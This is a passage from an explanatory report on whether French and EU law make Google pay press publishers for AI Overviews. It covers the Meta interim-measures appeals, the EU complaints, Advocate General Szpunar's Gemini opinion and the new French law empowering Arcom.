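Meta appealed on 6 August but had to obey the orders in the meantime. The Paris Court of Appeal rejected both of its challenges on 29 October. Boursorama's *La justice confirme que Meta doit négocier "de bonne foi"* (2026) quotes the judges as finding that Meta's methods relied on opaque, unverifiable data that only partly reflected how it used articles. They also held that Meta had caused the press serious and immediate harm, separate from the industry's long-term economic problems.

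The judges also said that a payment is fair only if it reflects both the nature and extent of the use and the economic value it creates, and that the platform must demonstrate both, according to an unofficial translation reported in Infobae's *Meta perdió su apelación en París y deberá negociar con la prensa* (2026). If courts apply this to Google, it would have to show what the press content in its summaries is worth to it, in addition to counting the links in them.

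*Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026) reports that Meta said it was disappointed, would keep complying and was considering its next steps. The ruling does not establish that Meta broke the law. Almost four months after the Autorité issued the orders, no resulting agreement had been announced, and DVP was still calling on Meta to carry them out fully and effectively.

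### What Benoît Cœuré said about AI Overviews

In its August statement, APIG quotes Benoît Cœuré, the Autorité's president, speaking at the press conference on the Meta decisions. In the English version published by CEPIC, he says that "protected content used by AI Overviews must be subject to remuneration under neighbouring rights".

APIG is the only known source for these words. The Autorité de la concurrence did not mention AI Overviews in its press release that day. APIG had an obvious interest in the quotation, but publicly misquoting the head of the authority it was asking for help would have been a considerable risk. The English version also misdates the €500 million fine to June 2022, when the Autorité had imposed it in July 2021.

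If the quotation is accurate, it suggests that Cœuré had a view on a question the Autorité left open in 2024, whether the neighbouring right covered Bard's use of articles. But a president's remark at a press conference is not a decision, and Cœuré made this one two weeks before the French launch. It also weakens Google's position less than APIG implies, because Google had already offered to pay under that right for press content in the summaries. The two sides still disagree about how much Google should pay and whether it needed permission first, and the quoted remark doesn't settle either point.

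### How close is the Meta case to Google's?

Publishers start from a better position with Google than they did with Meta, which makes an emergency harder to prove.

| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | None since early 2025 | Continue under existing licences |
| Promises on press negotiations | None that the Autorité had made binding | The 2022 commitments, until July 2027 |
| Data | Late, incomplete or refused | 22 items due on request, none specific to AI |
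| Payment method | Designed by Meta and changed during the talks | Designed by Google and sent to publishers in June |
| If talks fail | No arbitration under the interim measures | Either side can go to arbitration |

The Autorité de la concurrence found immediate harm in the Meta case largely because publishers were receiving no money while Meta still showed their articles. APIG cannot say the same about Google. It could point to lost visits, but publishers have not yet separated the effect of the summaries from that of Google's ranking updates and changes in Discover. APIG might do better to argue that it has lost the chance to negotiate a proper price, because the Autorité repeated its view in the Meta case that preventing publishers from getting proper value for their content is serious harm in itself.

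The two cases are most alike on data. Google sent publishers a long file on its payment method, much as Meta explained its experiment. The Autorité's objection to Meta would also apply to Google if publishers could follow Google's calculation but not build an alternative. To build one, they would need to know, for instance, how much advertising revenue comes from pages with summaries and how often those summaries draw on press articles. No public document shows whether APIG asked Google for such figures or Google refused to provide them.

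A Meta-style order would also repeat much of what the commitments already require, but publishers could gain from more specific terms. The Autorité could name AI Overviews and AI Mode, demand separate figures for them within 15 days and make any agreement cover the period since 22 July.

The Autorité could also restore the stricter 2020 rule on new products, which Google's 2022 commitments loosened and the Meta order repeats. This rule would probably not remove the summaries. The Autorité told Meta to keep its display as it was on the day of the decision, and a similar order against Google in 2027 would preserve a results page that already had AI Overviews at the top. The order might matter more for later features, such as AI summaries in Discover, if those features reduced visits to publishers' sites during negotiations.

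### The European investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025, seven months before the French launch. It is examining whether Google broke EU competition rules by using website publishers' content and YouTube videos for its AI services. A finding against Google could affect AI Overviews throughout the EU, including in France.

Publishers from other countries had already complained. In a complaint dated 30 June 2025, the Independent Publishers Alliance asked the Commission for an interim measure to prevent irreparable harm, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers* (2025). The European Publishers Council, a lobby for large media groups, complained separately about AI Overviews and AI Mode. It argued that Google has turned search from a service that sends people to other sites into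 an "answer engine" that keeps them on Google, according to Irish Examiner's *EU publishers file antitrust complaint against Google's AI services*.

On 29 October 2026, five French organisations added their own complaint to the European Commission. The specialist press federation FNPS and the magazine publishers' union SEPM joined the CPA, Geste and Spiil, which had protested together on launch day. The five told Journal du Net that no larger coalition of French publishers' associations had ever taken part in a case before the Commission.

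The complainants argue that publishers rely on Google to reach readers, so they can't easily refuse its terms. Google uses their content to produce answers that may replace visits to their sites, and publishers have no real control over this or clear information about it. The complainants say that Google is favouring its own services in this way and gradually driving publishers out of the market.

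According to Journal du Net, the complaint also alleges that Google launched the features without any negotiation or consultation. This is overstated, since Geste, Spiil and the CPA had acknowledged exchanges with Google before the launch. The claim that publishers lack control is stronger for the period before 31 August, when some sites did not yet have the opt-out control. Since then, it has depended on the argument that a publisher gains little by opting out on its own.

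The group's evidence is its own unpublished comparison of members' figures before and after the launch. Sources close to the case told Journal du Net that traffic, click-through rates and new subscriptions had fallen, and that media brands had dropped lower in the results. The lower placement is an effect of AI Overviews if summaries pushed the links down the screen, but not if Google's ranking system demoted the pages.

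The Commission can require Google to hand over internal data, so it does not have to rely on these figures. That data might include Google's own tests of how summaries affect clicks. For publishers, this power to obtain data may be the most useful part of the European case, even if a decision takes years.

Complaining in Brussels also suits the five organisations' members because EU competition law protects any website that depends on a dominant search engine. A recipe site or a price comparison service can therefore complain about lost visitors on the same grounds as a magazine. The French commitments concern payment under the neighbouring right, which the CPA's marketing businesses do not hold.

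### What each authority could order, and when

The Autorité can fine Google, as it did in 2024, if it finds that the company broke the commitments. If it treats the launch as a possible abuse, it can also impose interim measures like those against Meta. These can include suspending a practice and restoring the earlier situation, but only if nothing milder would deal with the emergency. APIG says it does not oppose the new services, so it has given the Autorité little reason to suspend them.

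EU law may limit the second option. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, a 2003 regulation prevents national authorities from applying the EU rule against abuse of dominance to the same conduct. The Autorité relied on that rule in the Meta decisions. It is debatable whether the Commission's case covers the same conduct as APIG's complaint, because the case concerns the use of content for AI and the complaint concerns broken promises about negotiation. APIG had good reason to base its complaint on the commitments apart from this problem, but doing so may also help it avoid the limit.

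Past cases give a rough idea of how long the Autorité might take.

| Earlier case | Time to a decision | Same interval from 11 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures against Google, 2020 | About 5 months | January 2027 |
| Fine for breaking the commitments, 2024 | About 8 months | April 2027 |
| Interim measures against Meta on APIG's complaint, 2026 | Almost 10 months | June 2027 |
| Google's commitments, accepted in 2022 | About 31 months | March 2029 |

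The 2024 case might have taken longer if Google had contested the findings. If this case takes as long as the Meta case, a decision will come less than two months before the commitments' first term ends in late July 2027. The Autorité must decide by then whether to renew them for another five years, and Google's conduct since the launch will presumably influence that choice.

The Commission can order a company to end an abuse, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or accept binding commitments from it. It can also impose interim measures if it has evidence of serious and irreparable damage. No such measures are publicly known to have followed the request of June 2025. The Commission's investigation has no fixed deadline.

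Appeals can add many more years. In 2019 the Commission fined Google €1.49 billion over contracts for search advertisements on other companies' websites. Reuters' *Coup dur pour Google* reports that a lower EU court annulled the fine in 2024, and that an adviser to the EU's highest court criticised that ruling in November 2026. The final judgment is due in 2027, eight years after the fine and eleven years after Google dropped the contract terms at issue.

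Turkey's competition authority imposed interim measures on Google as soon as it opened an investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *Türkiye’den Google’a tedbir kararı geldi*. Google must offer news publishers transparent terms that fairly reflect the economic value of their content, and must let them refuse AI uses without losing visibility in ordinary search. French publishers already have a control that Google says allows such a refusal, but no order requires Google to base its payments to them on the value their articles create.

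## Does French law make Google pay for AI summaries?

French law probably requires Google to get permission for a summary that retells a recent article so closely that readers no longer need the original, but not for one that only repeats the article's facts. No court is known to have applied the neighbouring right to AI Overviews. The best guide so far is an opinion about Google's Gemini chatbot that an adviser to the EU's highest court gave on 3 November 2026. Sixteen days later, the French Parliament adopted a law that should help publishers get data and a price from Google but does not settle which summaries need permission.

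### What the right covers

A neighbouring right belongs to someone who did not create a work but helped bring it to the public. Laugier explains that before 2019, French law gave such rights to performers, record producers, video producers and broadcasters. Article 15 of the EU copyright directive created one for press publishers, and France extended it to news agencies. Journalists' copyright in their articles is a separate right.

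The French rules are in five articles of the intellectual property code:

1. L. 218-1 names the holders: press publishers, including online news services, and news agencies.
2. L. 218-2 requires an online service to get permission before it reproduces a press publication in digital form or communicates it to the public, even in part.
3. L. 218-3 lets holders license the right themselves or entrust it to a collective body such as DVP.
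4. L. 218-4 covers how to assess the payment and what data the service must supply.
5. L. 218-5 entitles journalists and other authors to an "appropriate and equitable" share of the money.

The code defines a press publication as a collection of mainly journalistic writing that a publisher issues under a single title, updates regularly and takes editorial responsibility for. The publication's purpose must be to inform the public about the news "or other topics". A newspaper's crêpe recipe therefore qualifies, as does its political reporting.

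The code does not set a tariff. The payment should be a share of the direct or indirect revenue from the use, or otherwise a lump sum. It should reflect what publishers invest, how much they contribute to political and general news, and how heavily the service uses their work. Publishers and platforms have to turn those criteria into a figure themselves, which is why they argue so much about Google's payment method.

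The law lets a publisher refuse Google permission, give it for free, or charge for it. Unlike a tax, the payment is a fee for the publisher's permission.

Google does not need permission for hyperlinks, isolated words or "very short extracts". Neither the directive nor the code specifies how many words an extract can have. But under Article L. 211-3-1 of the code, the exception must not undermine publishers' right, as it would if the extracts replaced the article or spared readers from consulting it.

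The neighbouring right also lasts only two years, counted from 1 January of the year after publication, so articles from 2023 and earlier had already lost it when AI Overviews reached France. Copyright may still protect a recipe from 2021, but its publisher can no longer invoke the neighbouring right. This is a serious weakness because evergreen content, much of which is old, has lost the most search traffic.

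### Does a retelling count as a copy?

Google's systems can copy an article at two points when they answer a question about the news. They may make a technical copy when they retrieve the page, and they may reuse the article's wording in the answer. EU law defines reproduction broadly enough to include both. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) cites a definition that covers copies whether they are direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, partial or complete.

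The law is much less clear when a language model puts the article into new words. Courts have to allow some rewording without permission, because otherwise the first newspaper to report a factory closure could charge any online service that mentioned it. But they can't allow all rewording, because a model can reword any article in seconds, and the publishers' right would then be worth very little.

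### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

A Hungarian case may help answer this question. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, including an advertising-funded site with free articles about Lake Balaton, sued Google in Budapest. It claimed that Gemini had used its articles without permission between June 2023 and May 2024.

*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's main example. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described two things that were not in the article, a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and critics who worried about the environment.

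The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in April 2025, two about training language models and two about the models' answers. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General, proposed replies. Advocates General independently advise the judges before they decide.

Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions on training. *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, gives two reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. Szpunar added that EU law generally allows training on protected works under its exception for text and data mining. According to *AI And Copyright* (2026), an analysis by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, the main conditions are that the developer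 has lawful access to the material and the rightsholder has not reserved its rights.

If the Court agrees, French publishers could not use the neighbouring right to charge Google for training its models. They would have to base their claims on what happens when a model answers a question.

On answers, Szpunar's view is more favourable to publishers. A chatbot that retrieves an article and uses it to write an answer can infringe the publisher's right in either of two situations:

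- It gained access unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or another effective barrier.
- Its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

The second situation has two parts, and a publisher has to show both. An answer that satisfies readers with facts alone is lawful, even if the newspaper loses every click. Szpunar reasons that the right protects the investment in producing a publication and does not give publishers a monopoly on the news. Hannes Snellman points out that lost traffic is not enough to prove infringement. French publishers' evidence of falling click-through rates may therefore help them more before competition authorities than in a copyright case.

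A paraphrased answer can still be unlawful. Szpunar wants courts to ask whether the article's expression is still recognisable in it. If it is, the technical copies made during retrieval may also infringe copyright. EU law allows some temporary copies, but only for a lawful purpose, and producing an infringing answer is not one. Szpunar does not think the text and data mining exception covers this kind of retrieval.

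A publisher also has a right to control whether its publication is made available to the public. Chatbots would usually infringe that right only if their answers reused an article's expression systematically, not just once.

The company behind the chatbot is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible, effective measures to prevent it. Szpunar accepts that some copying will happen by accident and that his approach leaves some cases unclear.

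Like Company would probably lose under these tests. According to Hannes Snellman, Szpunar thought that the answer about dolphins did not seem to keep the article's recognisable expression and that Google seemed to have suitable safeguards. The Hungarian court would make the final assessment. Oddly, an answer full of invented details may be less likely to infringe this right than a faithful one, although the publisher may well prefer the faithful one.

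### Three possible answers

Suppose a regional newspaper reports that a biscuit factory will close in March, eliminating 140 jobs. The article opens with a night-shift worker who heard the news from a delivery driver, then describes the smell of butter that the town has woken to since 1954, and gives the figures only at the end. Someone then asks Google what is happening at the factory.

Google might answer with the bare facts that the factory will close in March and 140 people will lose their jobs. This probably needs no permission, as long as Google had lawful access to the article. It doesn't matter that the newspaper spent weeks confirming the closure or that the answer satisfies the reader.

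A close paraphrase is riskier for Google. An answer might begin with the worker and the driver, continue with the smell of butter and end with the job losses, using different words in every sentence. A search for matching text would find nothing, but anyone who had read the article would recognise it. If the answer is also detailed enough to replace the article, Google would probably need permission under Szpunar's approach. If it keeps only the order of events and drops most of the details, it is hard to predict whether Google would need permission.

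Google might instead copy one sentence and link to the article. The link needs no permission, and the sentence probably doesn't either if it is the one about the smell of butter, because readers would still have to open the article to learn about the closure. But an opening sentence can give the place, the date and the number of jobs. A publisher could then argue, under the condition in L. 211-3-1, that the extract spares people from reading the rest. Google could reply that readers are satisfied because they have the facts, which nobody owns.

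Google's payment offer depends on links rather than on these distinctions. A newspaper would earn an impression if Google linked to it for bare facts, even though the law probably requires no payment for them. It would earn nothing for a close paraphrase without a link, although that kind of answer is the most likely to need permission.

### Does the opinion apply to AI Overviews?

Like Company's case mainly concerns Gemini, but its arguments at the March 2026 hearing also covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Both features retrieve web pages and draw on them in their answers, as Gemini does, so much of Szpunar's reasoning should apply to them.

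The results could still differ because the user in the dolphin example asked for a summary of one article, while AI Overviews usually answer a general question from several pages. A reader is therefore less likely to recognise any one article's expression in them. Publishers should have a better case when Google relies on a single exclusive report, or when AI Mode gives a long answer that follows one source closely.

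Access is also a more complicated issue for Search than for a chatbot that gets around a paywall. Newspapers often let Google's crawler read subscriber articles so that they appear in search results. In that case, Google has not bypassed the paywall, so publishers would have to argue that they gave access for indexing and not for AI answers.

Szpunar gives publishers some support by rejecting Google's argument that they implicitly consent to chatbot use when they put articles online for free. But Google could now argue that sites that have not used the opt-out control have agreed to appear in the summaries. Publishers could answer that not opting out isn't the same as giving permission, especially when inclusion is the default. Szpunar's reasoning on free articles seems closer to the publishers' position, but it does not cover the opt-out control in France.

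Systematic copying would also be hard to prove, because the sources of a summary change so often that a publisher would have to save many answers and compare each one with its articles. The European Publishers Council, a lobby group, complains in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026) that rightsholders lack the information to show whether and how AI services have used their work.

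The council welcomed Szpunar's views on paraphrase and consent. Google, quoted by Landauro and Foo (2026) in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, emphasised the part of the opinion about training, which favours the company. Google also said that Gemini creates original outputs and does not replicate content, a claim that courts would have to check answer by answer.

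Some copyright scholars worry about favouring publishers too much. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe into a "licensing economy" dominated by foreign AI companies, without solving the problems of creators' consent and revenue sharing. The concern about revenue has some support in France, where many journalists say they have received nothing from publishers' existing licences.

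### No judgment yet

Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court. The judges usually follow their advisers, Landauro and Foo note, but they can reject an opinion or adopt only part of it. The Court had not ruled by the end of November 2026. A judgment is expected in 2027, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE*.

That judgment will matter in France because national courts must follow the Court's interpretation in similar cases. A French judge would still have to compare each summary with the article. The Court might also answer so narrowly that the legal position of AI Overviews remains unclear, for example by discussing only requests to summarise a named article.

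### What Parliament adopted on 19 November

The new French law leaves the neighbouring right largely unchanged but gives Arcom, the broadcasting and digital regulator, powers to enforce it. Erwan Balanant, the member of parliament who proposed the law, originally wanted the Autorité to settle price disputes after a year of failed talks. Parliament chose Arcom instead and shortened the wait to three months. It also cut the maximum fine from the first draft's 2% of worldwide turnover to 1%.

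Bouhadjera (2026) describes two procedures in the final text.

| | Dispute over data | Dispute over price |
|---|---|---|
| Who can go to Arcom | The publisher or agency | Either side |
| When | If the platform has not supplied adequate data within 30 days | After three months without an agreement |
| Time Arcom has to decide | Two months | Two months |
| What Arcom can do | Order the platform to supply the data, and fine it if it refuses | Choose a proposal that complies with the law, or set the price itself |

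The data must be reliable, complete and regularly updated. The fine of up to 1% of turnover is for defying an order to supply the data, not for making a low offer. One percent of the group turnover that the Autorité used for its 2024 fine would be almost €2.7 billion, more than ten times that fine. Arcom must consider the harm and the circumstances, so the actual fine could be far smaller.

Suppose a magazine asks Google for data and opens talks on 1 February 2027. If the data is inadequate, the magazine can complain to Arcom on 3 March and should have a decision by 3 May. It can ask Arcom to set a price as early as 1 May, and should then have one by 1 July. The process could therefore take five months. But a magazine that asks for a price on 1 May might have to propose one before it receives the data it needs to calculate it, so it may do better to wait a few weeks.

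A platform can challenge the price in the Paris Court of Appeal but normally has to pay in the meantime. The head of the court can suspend the decision if paying would have manifestly excessive consequences.

During talks, platforms may not make the publisher's content less visible or change its display to the publisher's disadvantage. According to Bouhadjera, the law does not specify whether a new summary that pushes the link down the page would count as such a change. Google and publishers could therefore have the same argument they already have over the 2022 commitments.

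The law also presumes that any title registered with the CPPAP, the joint commission that recognises press publications, holds the neighbouring right. If Google disagrees, it has to prove that the title does not qualify. Smaller specialist titles should benefit most, because platforms have sometimes questioned their eligibility. An unregistered title can still claim the right, but it has to show that it meets the definition.

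### How much does this change for Google?

Many of these rules are less new for Google than for other platforms, because its 2022 commitments already set deadlines for data and offers and allow arbitration. The law could matter more if the Autorité does not renew those commitments in 2027. The law also lets publishers go to a public regulator with a two-month deadline instead of an arbitral tribunal.

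Platforms that have made no such commitments face a bigger change. Publishers have had to take X to court. Laugier reports that in early 2026 a court ordered X to pay Agence France-Presse €170,000, and set a penalty of €30,000 a day if it did not give data to the Le Monde and Figaro groups.

EU law probably allows the French system. Italy already lets its communications regulator set a price when talks fail, and the Court of Justice upheld that arrangement on 12 May 2026 after a challenge by Meta. APIG welcomed the judgment the next day as confirmation that publishers can claim fair payment when they authorise a platform to use their work.

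On the day the French Parliament finished its work, though, Szpunar set out limits in another non-binding opinion, this time on a similar Belgian law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that he thinks a country may supervise negotiations and require platforms to share data, but only data that publishers need to work out the payment. In his view, publishers must keep that data confidential and must remain free to refuse permission or give it without payment, and both sides must remain free not to sign a contract.

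That last freedom could weaken Arcom's power over prices. If Arcom sets a price Google finds too high, Google might stop using the publisher's articles in its summaries. It did something similar with extracts in 2019. The new law protects publishers' visibility during talks, and under the 2022 commitments the outcome must not affect how Google displays a publisher's content. Once those commitments end, publishers may have less protection if Google responds this way.

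### When will the law take effect?

On 19 November the law still had to be promulgated and published before it could take effect. Under the French constitution, the president normally has 15 days to promulgate a law after Parliament sends it to the government, which puts the deadline in early December. The 15 days stop running if, for instance, 60 deputies or 60 senators refer the law to the Constitutional Council. A challenge from the National Assembly seems unlikely because all 59 deputies who voted on 12 November supported the law, although most of the 577 deputies did not vote.

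Arcom may also have to wait before it can use all its powers. The law lets it collect publicly accessible data from platforms, including data that users can see only after logging in. The Senate committee's version of June 2026 required the government to consult the data protection authority and set safeguards by decree first. If the final text keeps that requirement, Arcom cannot begin automated collection until the government issues the decree.

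Money is another constraint. In Journal du Net's *Le Parlement adopte définitivement une loi sur les droits voisins*, Marc Feuillée of APIG says that Arcom needs the means to apply the law and that this depends on the 2027 budget. Arcom would need staff who can check advertising data and algorithms to judge what a search engine owes hundreds of titles, within two months of each request. The Senate committee wanted Arcom to be able to charge platforms for outside experts, which could ease some of the pressure on its budget.

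Laugier has also asked the government to consider giving publishers and agencies some of the money from Arcom's future fines. The press received none of the €750 million in fines that the Autorité imposed on Google.

### What do journalists get?

Publishers welcomed the law. Feuillée told Agence France-Presse that platforms would no longer be able to drag out negotiations or hide what they do with articles, and DVP said the law addressed unequal access to economic data. The Syndicat national des journalistes, a journalists' union, called the law "remarkably empty" for its members. The union says many professional journalists have received nothing under the neighbouring right in seven years, and blames publishers.

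The law now requires publishers and agencies to tell the organisations that negotiate for journalists how much platforms have paid. Confidential contracts have often hidden that figure, making it hard for unions to negotiate journalists' share.

But Parliament did not guarantee journalists a minimum share. A committee of the National Assembly had voted for at least 25%, the share Le Monde agreed with its journalists in 2024. The full Assembly removed that minimum in March, preferring to leave the share to collective bargaining. When bargaining fails, a commission created by the 2019 law can set the share. It has awarded journalists 18% at the Ebra group and at 20 Minutes, and 25% at Sud-Ouest.

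If a newspaper received €100,000 from Google, its journalists would share €18,000 at the lower rate and €25,000 at the higher one. The union objects partly to the law and partly to publishers that have not yet paid their journalists any share.

### What the law leaves to Arcom and the courts

Laugier's June report named generative AI in Google's search engine as the next issue for the neighbouring right, but none of the articles the Senate committee adopted dealt with it. Bouhadjera notes that the final law creates no general system of payment for training AI. It makes the existing right easier to enforce for whatever uses it already covers.

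Google has offered to pay for press content in the summaries, so publishers may never need a court to decide whether the right applies to the summaries. The question could still come up if the two sides disagree on price. Google could tell Arcom that most summaries only repeat facts and that the part requiring permission is worth little, and publishers could reply that the summaries retell their articles closely enough to replace them. Arcom would have to take a position on that disagreement to set a price. A publisher that opens talks early in 2027 could get Arcom's answer before the Court of Justice rules.
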